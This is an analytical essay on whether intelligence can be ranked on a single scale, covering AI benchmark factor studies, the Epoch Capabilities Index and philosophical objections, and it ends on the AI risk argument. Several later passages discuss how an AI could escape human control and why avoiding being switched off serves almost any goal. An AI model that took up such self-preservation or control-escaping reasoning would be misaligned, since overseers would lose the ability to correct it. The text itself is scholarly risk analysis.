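Saying that machines will become more intelligent than people means ranking two things that each have many abilities. In a *full ordering*, for any two systems, either one is more intelligent or they are equal. A *partial ordering* leaves some pairs unranked, as Yudkowsky's comparison of systems with the same resources did. The most cautious partial ordering is *dominance*, in which system A ranks above system B if A does at least as well on every problem and better on at least one.

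Here are three invented systems, marked out of 100 on three tasks:

| | Chess | Translation | Circuit design |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| System B | 60 | 80 | 50 |
| System C | 30 | 95 | 75 |

A dominates B, so B can't rank above A unless someone gives a task a negative weight. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A is better at chess and C is better at the other two tasks. To rank them, someone has to decide how much each task counts. With equal weights, A wins by 80 to about 67. If chess counts for a tenth of the total and the other two tasks share the rest equally, C wins by 79.5 to 76.5.

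Dominance therefore doesn't depend on anyone's opinion about which tasks matter, but it becomes rarer as the list of tasks grows. If ten abilities were unrelated and no scores tied, one system would dominate the other in only one pair out of 512. If abilities rise and fall together, dominance is much more common, and most sensible ways of weighting them give nearly the same ranking. So how far one can treat intelligence as a single quantity is partly an empirical question.

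### The single scale

Yudkowsky has pictured intelligence as a line, with mice and chimpanzees near the bottom and a dull person and a brilliant one close together above them. He argues that the gap between the two people looks large because people mostly compare themselves with one another. If so, a machine would cross the human range quickly.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) find a similar picture in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which describes a system that starts far below the human baseline, reaches it, later matches the combined intellect of humanity and finally goes far beyond that. Hendrycks and colleagues score ten abilities separately but compare overall intelligence to an engine's horsepower. This comparison makes intelligence seem easier to measure than it is, because engineers can measure an engine's power without first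 deciding how much each part matters.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that predictions of exponential growth in intelligence rely on a scale of this kind. These predictions and Yudkowsky's claim of a small gap need more than a full ordering, because they are claims about distances. The finishing order of a race, for example, doesn't show how far apart the runners were. Claims about distances require at least an *interval scale*, on which one unit means the same amount everywhere, as a degree Celsius does. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that IQ does not provide one, since the step from 85 to 100 equals the step from 130 to 145 only because of the bell curve that testers use.

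### Strange intelligence and savant systems

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject the idea of a single scale of intelligence. They define intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, but add that the system must achieve its goals by using information. There are many kinds of goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. Reducing this to one number requires sorting tasks into types and weighting the types, and they think nobody has a principled way of doing either. If one model gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another, about equally plausible model will give a very different number.

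Whether we model intelligence as one quantity or many abilities would matter less if all abilities were strongly correlated, but it is doubtful that they are. Animal species tend to be good at what their own way of life requires and poor at much else. Human vision involves extremely complex processing, but it isn't clear that it belongs in the same category as solving verbal puzzles. When abilities are only weakly correlated, a single number leaves out most of what one would want to know about a system.

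Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence *familiar* and the intelligence of AI *strange*. Because AI systems have different architectures and histories from ours, they expect these systems to be superhuman in some fields, subhuman in others, and prone to odd mistakes even where they excel. For example, someone can alter a photograph in ways no person would notice and make image-labeling software mislabel it. Experiments by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues in 2019 suggested that the software was responding consistently to real features of the image that people can't see, although critics have taken such errors as proof that it understands nothing. Humans make mistakes of their own when they see optical illusions, and we don't conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

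The philosopher Susan Schneider uses the term *savant system* for AI that is better than most adults at some things and worse at others. She includes current chatbots, which are too versatile to be narrow AI but still fail at some things most adults find easy. She contrasts them with "strict AGI", which would be indistinguishable from a normal person on ordinary cognitive tasks. To meet that standard, developers would have to make chatbots worse at several things. AI may therefore never go through a humanlike stage, and people who expect that stage to warn them of superintelligence could be unprepared.

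Schneider's warning is compatible with a single scale. As Chilson and Schwitzgebel put it, everyone who climbs a mountain passes the three-quarters mark, though by different paths. They go further and deny that the mountain has a well-defined summit.

Their case against a full ordering is strong, but it doesn't rule out dominance, where one system is at least as good as another at everything, because no plausible reweighting of abilities can reverse that ranking. Their forecast is weaker. They consider savant-like systems much more likely than general superintelligence, since machines built differently from people will probably keep different weaknesses. But a machine could have different relative strengths and weaknesses from a person and still be better at everything. The games in ARC-AGI-3, for example, looked like a human strength until GPT-6 Astra played them in September 2026.

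### Do the abilities of AI models go together?

Researchers can test this by collecting many models' scores on *benchmarks* (standard sets of test problems). They then use factor analysis, or the related method of principal component analysis, to see how few underlying numbers would reproduce the scores. If one number per model accounts for most of the variation, the models differ mainly in overall level. In tests of people, the first such number typically accounts for 40 to 60 per cent of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

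Early results on AI disagreed. Burnell and others, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), found three factors: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (skill at predicting text). Two models, BLOOM and GPT-NeoX, came top in language modelling but were mediocre in the other two. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) notes that their sample contained only 29 models. Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), used 12 tests and 591 models and found one general factor that accounted for 65.6 per cent of the variation. But that factor alone fitted the data poorly, so they had to add a weaker one for knowledge, reading and writing. They preferred to call what they had found achievement rather than intelligence.

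Later studies still differ on how many factors there are. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, report one general factor across 156 models and ten benchmarks. *From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025), which covers 60 models and 44 tasks, finds that broad abilities such as reasoning split into several distinct skills.

Krakauer examined how the general factor changes over time. He gathered results for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, of which 19 had scores on all five of his main benchmarks. These covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. One component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation. Part of the reason is that newer models do better than older ones on every benchmark. When he subtracted the trend over time from each benchmark, the figure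 fell to 77 per cent.

He also analysed each period separately, leaving out the science benchmark:

| Models released | Number of models | Variation due to first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks the fall after early 2024 reflects growing specialisation, as some models began to reason at length before answering. He may be right, but four models are far too few to show this, and he treats the result as provisional.

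Another of his arguments for hidden specialisation is weaker than it looks. After he removed the general factor from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten pairs of benchmarks had negative correlations, and the average was −0.24. But all five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the factor, so what remains of a model's scores must add up to roughly zero, and a positive remainder on one benchmark must be offset by a negative one on another. This alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25, whatever the models' abilities. The pairs that stayed positively correlated are more informative. They include competition mathematics with graduate science, and school mathematics with programming.

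### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes the most developed single scale for AI models. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results from about 40 benchmarks into one number per model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows this formula:

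expected score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

Each model has one capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. If the slope is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73 per cent, and a model two units above it 88 per cent. With a steeper slope, a small gain in capability raises the score more.

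A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Overlaps in which models were tested on each benchmark let them compare models that had no benchmark in common. The scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

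The formula allows each model only one capability, so it would produce one number per model even if the abilities were unrelated. Ho and colleagues write that the assumption behind it is "of course not the case" and that they chose it for simplicity. The better evidence for a common factor is that the formula accounted for an average of 71 per cent of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results. Its errors differed between model families. Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite.

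Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the same kind of data. The first component accounted for only about half of the variation, compared with 90 per cent in Krakauer's study of five benchmarks. The methods also differ in other ways, but the contrast suggests that the result depends heavily on which tests are included. Models scored higher on a second component, which was of borderline significance, if they were good at long practical tasks on a computer and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this component were all versions of Claude.

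The ECI ranks models more reliably than it measures how far apart they are. The gaps between models depend on the exact shape of the S-curve, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that other curves can fit the scores equally well.

### Putting people on the scale

A ranking of AI models does not show how any of them compares with a person. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab tried to add people to the index in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) and found that a single score could not describe both people and models. Most people do almost perfectly on certain visual puzzles and no better than chance on graduate-level science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A single scale of difficulty can't rank the puzzles as both easier and harder than the science questions.

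The Lab therefore gave each test-taker four abilities, each named after the benchmarks that depended on it most. In late August 2026, it estimated that the leading models were above every group of people, including committees of experts, on scientific knowledge and reasoning. It estimated that they were about level with a skilled generalist on long practical tasks, and probably above the average person but below experts on abstract puzzles. These estimates are shaky because the Lab had scores for only 6 per cent of the combinations of test-taker and benchmark, and four of its ten runs put the leading models below the average person on the puzzles. The estimates also predate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

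To get a stable answer, the Lab had to assume an ordering of the human groups. It used dominance, assuming that skilled generalists never beat domain experts on any of the four abilities, and that no member of a committee beats the committee as a whole. It did not rank top individual performers against committees of experts, because neither is obviously better at everything.

Even when people and models score similarly, they may fail for different reasons. Haznitrama and colleagues gave both a game in which the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and must avoid boxes already ruled out. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 from memory and 0.98 when they could see a record of earlier moves, so memory was their main difficulty. The models always had the record, yet several scored close to zero on the harder picture version. GPT-5's score rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the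 pictures, although the text added no new information.

Models resemble one another much more closely. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimated eight abilities for each of several AI systems and found broadly the same pattern of strengths and weaknesses at different overall levels. Language and factual memory were among the strongest abilities in nearly all of them, and planning actions was among the weakest. Systems like these are easy to rank against each other, but the ranking doesn't help compare them with a person whose strengths lie elsewhere.

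### What a common factor would show

A common factor means that a model's results on some benchmarks help predict its results on others. It doesn't follow that one inner ability produces them all. Psychologists have disputed the same point about *g* since Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that tests could correlate because they draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities.

Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor in AI benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claude's uneven profile is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic invested heavily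 in Claude's programming ability, but Claude did not become exceptional at mathematics.

Shared training data could also produce a common factor, since most language models learn from much the same internet text. Scale could too, because more computing power can improve a model at many things at once. Krakauer's adjustment for release date removes only part of the effect of scale, as models released in the same month can differ greatly in size.

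The correlation between benchmarks also depends on which models are tested. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, nearly as high between different subjects as within one. But it warns that correlations will be high when the models were released many years apart, because such models rank in the same order on almost any test. A sample of only recent models can show lower correlations. Adding AlphaGo or a program that predicts protein structures would probably weaken the general factor further, but these programs can't take most of the tests, so they are never in the sample.

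In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that evaluators don't need to assume a common ability behind a model's results. They define *generality* as a model's average performance over a range of tasks. They distinguish it from *stability*, the assumption that a fixed set of tests stays representative, and from *realism*, the assumption that intelligence is an inner property that explains the results. In their thought experiment, three engineers build robots for handball, badminton and polo. One trains a robot on all three sports and succeeds. Another trains a robot only on handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and fails because the sports make incompatible demands.

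The example shows that an engineer can aim for breadth without believing in a common ability. It can't show that AI models lack one, since Dhar and colleagues built the incompatibility into the story. Their average still depends on how much each task counts.

They recognise that an average can hide important differences, such as whether a model fails at trivial tasks or only at the hardest ones. They therefore also measure generality, counting a model as more general when its successes are spread over a narrower range of difficulty. Used alone, this measure gives strange results. A system that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about thirty times as general as one that solves everything up to difficulty 10, so evaluators would also need to measure how much each system can do.

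### What the risk argument loses

If intelligence can't be measured on a single scale, a prediction that it will grow exponentially doesn't specify what will grow. Yudkowsky's claim that the gap in intelligence between people is small becomes a separate claim about each skill, and some of those claims may be false.

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion is less affected if intelligence is many abilities, because it depends on skill at designing machines. The concept of superintelligence also remains usable, since a machine that outperformed every person in every ability would be more intelligent under any sensible weighting of those abilities. Bostrom's definition is slightly weaker, requiring this only in "virtually all domains".

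If one underlying ability governs everything, a machine that is superhuman at programming is probably also good at strategy and persuasion. People who argue that AI is dangerous can't assume this if the abilities are separate, and have to show that the machine has each one it would need to escape human control. In Epoch AI's contingent world, it would have them only if developers had worked on them, though developers have a reason to work on planning and finding flaws in software because customers want both.

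Absurd mistakes in one field also stop being reassuring, because a system that makes them may still be dangerous in another. In *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Sotos (2021) is concerned about software that far exceeds people in only one or a few domains, which he too calls savant. A malicious person could use such software to design a deadly microbe, even if the software could do nothing else. People would keep some advantages over a savant system acting by itself, but these would help only if they were in fields that mattered for stopping it.

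## Whether the concept keeps its content without a human reference

Some critics raise a more basic doubt than how to weight a machine's abilities. They suspect that "intelligence" has a clear meaning only while people serve as the example, so a definition without humans in it describes nothing that a machine could have more of. No single critic states this objection in full. A reconstruction from several people's remarks has four steps:

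1. Ranking systems by intelligence requires choosing problems and deciding how much each one counts.
2. Only human abilities and interests can supply that choice.
3. So a definition that leaves humans out ranks nothing.
4. So the claim that a machine is far more intelligent than people is either empty or a claim about human tasks.

The first step is hard to deny. Legg and Hutter's ranking of agents depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, and no learning method does better on average than any other if all possible problems count equally. Most of the disagreement is about whether only people can choose the problems, because the last two steps depend on that.

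### Who holds which part

The web developer Maciej Cegłowski comes closest to making the whole objection. In his talk *Superintelligence* (2016), he complained that the meaning of "general intelligence" changes with the context. It can mean reasoning like a person, skill at designing AI, understanding human behaviour, command of language or making correct predictions. He said we have no way to define intelligence "except just pointing to ourselves", so we don't know whether it is a quantity that can be maximised. He suggested that human-level intelligence might be a trade-off, and that anything much cleverer might be crippled by existential despair.

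MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017) deals mostly with whether arguments about AI risk shift between meanings of a term. It grants that the best of these arguments use vague terms but denies that they use one term in two senses, and it adds that paraphrasing "general intelligence" away changes the debate little. It addresses whether the concept has any content beyond the human example by comparing people with mice. People are better at building submarines, particle accelerators and medicines. MIRI argues that some fairly general ability must explain all three, because none of them existed while the human brain was evolving and the brain has no separate modules for marine engineering and biochemistry.

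This is good evidence that some abilities are more general than others. It doesn't fully answer Cegłowski, because all three tasks are human achievements, so choosing them still uses humans as the reference. But he may not believe the whole objection himself. When he sets out the premises of the argument he is attacking, he says it is an empirical question whether the smartest possible mind is twice as smart as people or sixty thousand times as smart. It couldn't be an empirical question if the concept of intelligence were empty.

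Goldfeder and colleagues accuse other researchers of circular reasoning for defining generality in human terms and then presenting humanity as the model of it. They find this mistake in two common claims. The first is that an average educated adult can do a very wide range of things, to which they reply that this adult can't play chess like a grandmaster or compose like Beethoven. The second is that humans as a whole are general because they can specialise in anything, from plumbing to advanced mathematics. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that people adapt well only to the kinds of task that mattered in human evolution, and that many animals outperform people at some tasks, such as echolocation.

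Their paper gives the objection less support than it seems to. They write that Magnus Carlsen is "not objectively good at chess", only good by human standards. This claim requires a measure of chess skill that doesn't depend on people, so they accept that ability can be ranked without a human reference for at least one problem. They object to the word "general", not to the idea that one system can be better than another.

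Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, the term they propose in place of AGI, also refers to humans. This isn't strictly inconsistent, since they allow human performance as a reference point in the early stages of development, and their measure, speed of learning, doesn't refer to people. But their definition covers tasks outside the human domain only if these "have utility", which they don't define. They mention two candidates, economic value and societal agreement, and both depend on what people want. So they rely on human interests to exclude useless tasks, as we would expect from the second step of the objection.

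### LeCun and Hassabis

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper, had already argued about this in public with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* describes their December 2025 exchange. LeCun said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence, because people use the phrase for human-level intelligence and human intelligence is highly specialised. He said people are terrible at chess because they lack the memory to search through enough possible moves.

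Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with *universal* intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But a general system, in his sense, has an architecture that could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and he thinks human brains and the largest AI models come close to this. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that people are general in neither sense, because finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of possible problems.

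Neither standard is much use for ranking systems. A home computer from the 1980s could also run any learning program with enough added memory and time, so it would rank equal to a physicist if Hassabis's test were taken literally.

Measuring generality by the share of all possible problems that a system can handle works no better. A rule that gives a yes-or-no answer based on 100 yes-or-no facts has to cover about 10³⁰ combinations of those facts. Most such rules follow no pattern, so the only way to record one is to list about 10³⁰ answers, which is more than any brain or computer could hold. People and mice can therefore both learn practically none of these rules, and a measure that scores them equally misses the abilities that let people build submarines. A useful notion of generality needs a narrower class of problems than everything computable.

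LeCun doesn't accept the objection's conclusion. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), an interview, he says he has no doubt that machines will one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum discussion, quotes him as accepting that they will eventually surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent. One commenter there suggests that a reasonable version of his complaint would only ask people to say "human-level AI" instead of "AGI". That seems right. His own account of intelligence on the podcast doesn't mention humans. He describes it as predicting the consequences of actions and using those predictions to plan.

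### Choosing problems without people

The second step would be false if anything other than human abilities and interests could determine the choice of problems. Chess ratings are a partial counterexample. Programmers can rate chess engines entirely from games that the engines play against one another, and these ratings predict which engine will win. Human ability therefore isn't needed to rank systems on a given problem. However, people invented chess, and engines play it because people are interested in it, so human interests still determine the choice of problem.

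Goldfeder and colleagues use echolocation as evidence that human intelligence isn't general, but it also shows that important problems can come from somewhere other than people. A bat catches insects in the dark by listening for echoes, and one could rank bats by how many they catch in an hour. People are bad at this and hardly ever need to do it. It would matter just as much to bats if biologists had never studied it, because a bat that can't do it starves.

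Under natural selection, organisms faced problems long before there were people. Heat, drought, disease and predators determined which problems counted, and how much, by killing the organisms that failed to solve them. Natural selection can also count as a problem-solver, as it did for Yudkowsky, because it produced eyes and wings, though it has none of the mental abilities that people use to design things.

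People also easily make themselves the reference when they measure evolutionary success. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, Klotz (2026) argues that people judge a species' success by its technology, culture and control of its environment, and then conclude that intelligence, which produces these things, is the key to success. He suggests persistence, or how long a lineage lasts before it dies out, as a measure that doesn't favour intelligent species. Horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years, about 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, and cyanobacteria have lasted at least 2.7 billion years.

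Persistence can be defined without reference to humans, but it isn't a measure of intelligence. Cyanobacteria have persisted far longer than people, and the oldest rocks on Earth, at about four billion years, have persisted longer than both. Klotz doesn't claim that persistence measures intelligence. He uses it to question how valuable intelligence is.

This suggests a better defence of the second step. Many measures don't refer to humans, and to decide which of them measures *intelligence*, we have to check them against cases where people already use the word, the clearest of which is humans. Carnap's test of similarity checks a proposed definition against existing usage in the same way.

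People helped settle which property the word "intelligence" refers to, but it doesn't follow that the property is a human one. People first knew temperature by touch. Touch is an unreliable guide to temperature, since on a cold day a metal railing feels colder than a wooden one at the same temperature. Thermometers measure temperature without reference to human touch, even in places where skin could not survive.

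### A rock with a goal

A definition based on achieving goals can also become empty if it doesn't limit which goals one may attribute, because everything then counts as perfectly intelligent at doing whatever it does. If a rock's goal is to lie where it is, the rock succeeds completely and uses no energy. If every place it could have been counts as a possible outcome, its goal also covers only a tiny fraction of the possible outcomes, so by results per unit of energy the rock is more intelligent than any person who ever lived.

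Legg and Hutter's measure avoids this problem because the goals come from the environment. A measure like Yudkowsky's, which uses the system's own goals, needs some constraint on which goals one may attribute to the system. The objection would regain some force if that constraint depended on people.

Yudkowsky's constraint is that a goal must shorten the description of what happens. Suppose a toy robot on a grid of 1,024 squares makes ten trips from different starting squares, each 20 steps long, with four possible directions at each step. Listing all 200 steps takes 400 bits. If every trip ends on the same square by a direct route, naming that square takes 10 bits, and the steps need at most another 200 because a direct route leaves at most two directions open at each step. Describing the robot as heading for that square therefore cuts the description from 400 bits to about 210, and lets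 us predict where the next trip will end.

The description "it doesn't move" already fully predicts the rock's behavior. Adding that the rock wants to stay there makes the description longer but no more accurate.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett reached a similar conclusion about a lectern. He used the term *intentional stance* for predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. According to the essay *The Intentional Stance* (2014), he thought this strategy was plainly unjustified for his lectern because talk of purposes adds nothing to what we can already predict. The essay objects that his argument assumes we are not the sort of people who see a purpose in every object. If the test depends on who is making the predictions, it may still rely on a human reference.

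Dennett also imagined a Martian who can chart the physical path of everything on Earth but doesn't think in terms of beliefs and desires. Lancaster University's *The intentional stance* quotes him as writing that an Earthling's successful predictions would look marvellous and inexplicable to anyone without the intentional strategy. People tend to end up where they want to be despite detours, and the Martian has missed this real pattern in what they do. How useful the pattern is depends on the predictor, since a being that already knew every particle's path would gain nothing from it. But any predictor with limited information could use it, whether or not it was human.

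*Agents and Devices* (2018) turns this into a calculation. It assumes that every physical system can be described either as an agent, which pursues goals, or as a device, which responds mechanically to its inputs. The method finds the goal that best explains the system's behaviour and the mechanical rule that best explains it, allowing for occasional random actions in both cases. It then compares how probable the behaviour is under each description. The result is a probability that the system is an agent, which depends partly on the observer's background knowledge and biases. The paper describes its definition as "mostly non-anthropocentric" and recommends checking how far it matches human judgements, which implies that the definition does not simply restate them.

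*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable, because whether a system meaningfully pursues a goal depends on what one counts as meaningful, a choice the paper calls arbitrary. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) argues that inferring agency from behaviour alone is circular and proposes examining the mechanisms that produce the behaviour instead. A rock would presumably fail this test too, because it has no mechanism that detects how things are going and responds.

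These proposals differ in many ways, but none of them uses human ability as the standard. They use the length of a description, what an observer knows or what is inside the system, and an alien or a computer program could apply any of them. Someone has to choose a constraint, and so far only people have done so. But people can choose a concept that doesn't refer to humans, as they did when they defined "planet".

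### Ranking without weights

Even if nobody can justify a set of weights, some systems still rank above others by dominance, meaning that they do at least as well on every task and better on at least one. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes a similar argument. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour, and a sperm whale can dive deep in the sea. People have flown faster and gone deeper in machines they designed. These tasks come from the animals' own ways of life, so they weren't chosen to favor people.

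The comparison is still unfair in another way, because it matches one bird against generations of engineers with factories. A lone person with no equipment would lose to both animals. The comparison shows only what human problem-solving can achieve when it accumulates over centuries.

Dominance is also almost impossible to achieve if every conceivable problem counts. For any two agents that behave differently, someone can describe an environment that rewards what one does and punishes what the other does. For example, the rock does better than the engineer in an environment that rewards only staying motionless. A definition based on dominance doesn't need to weight problems, but it still has to specify which ones count.

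*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?* admits that nobody has a mature theory of generality. It calls an intelligence more general if it can predict and steer in a wider range of environments, but offers no way to measure the range. Instead it gives the example of Alice and Beth, who move to a new town. Alice memorises the routes to the shops and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on the routes she has memorised, so Beth isn't better on every route. Beth's knowledge is still more general in an obvious sense, because she can find her way to hundreds of addresses and Alice to only a few. The comparison is easy because the town determines which addresses to count. Intelligence in general has no comparable list of environments, unless the environments in the actual world can serve as one.

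### Problems that the world sets

Real problems share much of their structure, so one way of learning can succeed at many of them. This explains how MIRI's examples (submarines, particle accelerators and medicines) could draw on one ability. But physics alone doesn't determine whose problems the definition should include.

One could narrow the choice of problems to those that come up in pursuing many different goals. MIRI points out that a system will achieve more of almost any goal if it keeps operating. Energy, materials and accurate information are useful for most goals too. A machine that was good at getting these things would have an advantage whether its goal was to make paperclips or write poetry. Choosing problems this way doesn't require knowing what people are good at or interested in.

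It is hard to specify what "almost any goal" covers. For every goal that energy helps with, someone can invent another that consists in having as little energy as possible. If all these goals counted equally, energy would be no more useful than its absence. Counting only the goals that developers are likely to give a machine would make the concept depend on human interests again. One could instead count only goals that require changing the world in some lasting way. This restriction doesn't refer to people and is probably good enough to identify some widely useful abilities. It therefore supplies a class of problems, but it is too loose to determine their exact weights, such as how much getting energy should count compared with avoiding being switched off.

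### A human unit and human content

In the fourth step, any comparison with people counts as a claim about human tasks. This confuses the unit of a measurement with the thing measured. From 1889 to 1960, the metre was the distance between two marks on a platinum-iridium bar near Paris. Anyone who gave a mountain's height in metres was comparing it with that bar, but the mountain would have been just as tall if the bar had melted. Similarly, a researcher can say that a machine learned a game in half as many moves as a person without implying that learning games is an essentially human ability.

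Some abilities can't be defined without reference to humans. Cegłowski parodies the intelligence explosion with a robot that spends a weekend making itself funnier, until it is tens of thousands of times funnier than any human and its makers die laughing. The robot's jokes are funny because they amuse people, so with no people left, a measure of its funniness would mean nothing. If intelligence were like humour in this way, the fourth step would be correct.

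Much of what the risk arguments are about can be tested without comparing a machine with a human. The rules of chess determine who has won, and a program either runs correctly or it doesn't. Persuasion is a less clear case because testing it requires people. But the people are there to be persuaded, as locks are there to be picked in a test of lock-picking, and the test doesn't require comparing the machine with a human persuader.

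The analogy with the metre is limited because nobody knows how to add up intelligence as we add up lengths. Two metre bars laid end to end make two metres, and every length is some number of metres. Two people working together aren't twice as intelligent in any agreed sense, and "ten times as intelligent as a person" has no definite meaning, although "ten times as fast" does. People are also good at some problems and bad at others, so human ability provides a separate unit for each problem, rather than one for intelligence overall. Distinguishing unit from content therefore shows that a comparison with people needn't be about people, but it doesn't give us a scale for measuring intelligence.

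### Why the comparison is with people

Risk arguments can compare AI with humans and still use a definition of intelligence that doesn't mention humans. Similarly, an engineer who wants to know whether a town will flood compares the height of the river with the height of the town's flood wall, although the definition of height doesn't mention walls. The engineer picks that wall because the water would have to come over it to reach the houses. Risk arguments compare AI with humans for much the same reason, since people are in control now and so are the ones who could lose it. If another species ran the world, the same argument would compare machines with that species, and the definition of intelligence could stay the same.

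This explains why humans appear in an argument that doesn't define intelligence by them. It also narrows the question to the contests on which control depends, because ranking higher in general doesn't guarantee winning a particular contest. Cegłowski pointed out that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not have talked an unwilling cat into its carrier. In the 1930s, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to kill large numbers of emus, and the emus won by scattering and avoiding battle.

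MIRI replies that a machine with an internet connection could hire someone to catch the cat. It also argues that repeated encounters favour the more intelligent side. People once fought rats with clubs and cats, and now use traps, poison and birth control. This may well be right over many encounters, but people trying to keep control of a machine also want to know about the early ones. They have to ask how well the machine can get past their particular defences, so the problems used in the comparison depend partly on people. But people matter here as the machine's opponents, and one could still define its skill without using human skill as the standard.

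### What survives

The first step of the objection needs only a small correction. Anyone who ranks systems by intelligence has to choose a class of problems, but they don't have to decide how much each problem counts when one system is at least as good as another at all of them.

The second step, that only human abilities and interests can supply the choice of problems, is false. Problems also come from bats, from natural selection, and from the needs that many goals share. People did fix the word's meaning by applying it to themselves, and they decide which problems are worth studying, but neither fact makes human ability part of the definition.

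The third step holds only for a definition that tries to cover every possible problem without favouring any. Once someone specifies a class of problems, a definition that doesn't refer to humans can rank many pairs of systems, though usually not all.

The fourth step considers only an empty claim and a claim about human tasks, and omits a claim about problems that come from elsewhere. Even limiting the claim to human tasks would barely weaken the risk arguments. A machine far better than people at everything people do or care about would be better at running armies and protecting computer networks, which is alarming enough without a definition of intelligence that makes no reference to humans.

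The remaining, weaker claim is that intelligence is relative to a chosen class of problems. The concept can be relative and still have content, as speed does. A passenger walking along a train has one definite speed relative to the carriage and another relative to the ground. Similarly, the claim that a machine is far more intelligent than people is incomplete unless the speaker specifies at which problems.

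## Which sense of intelligence each premise of the risk argument needs

The standard argument that superintelligent AI threatens humanity has two premises, both about intelligence. The control premise is that superintelligent AI is possible and would escape human control. The orthogonality thesis is that intelligence at any level can serve any goal. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably. But they argue that "intelligence" then has a different sense in each premise, so the conclusion does not follow.

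A more obviously invalid argument has the same fault. Banks lend money, and the Thames has two banks, so the Thames has two moneylenders. Both premises are true, but "bank" means something different in each.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found hardly any scholarly work that argues rigorously against the existential-risk view. They name Müller and Cannon's paper as an exception.

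### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon read the control premise as a claim about *general intelligence*, meaning intelligence like a human's but more of it. They base this on Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which compares a machine with people. They read the orthogonality thesis as a claim about *instrumental intelligence*, which is skill at finding effective means to any given goal. When Bostrom states the thesis, he says that by "intelligence" he roughly means a capacity for instrumental reasoning.

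Müller and Cannon also count Legg and Hutter's definition and classical decision theory as instrumental. In decision theory, an agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each available action and takes the action with the highest total. The agent starts with these values, and better reasoning doesn't change them.

People can question whether their goals are worth having. If a superintelligence could do so better than any human, it would not follow that it could have any goal just because instrumental reasoning can serve any goal. One might reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part, while the machine that escapes control would also have the rest of general intelligence.

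The argument could still work if one sense of "intelligence" made both premises true. Müller and Cannon try each sense in turn.

### Using general intelligence throughout

Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis loses its plausibility if "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could reflect on this goal and give it up. A defender of the thesis might say that a superintelligent machine could not reflect on its goals, would not do so, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting on the change. Müller and Cannon reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so they see no reason to expect less of a machine that exceeds people in virtually every domain.

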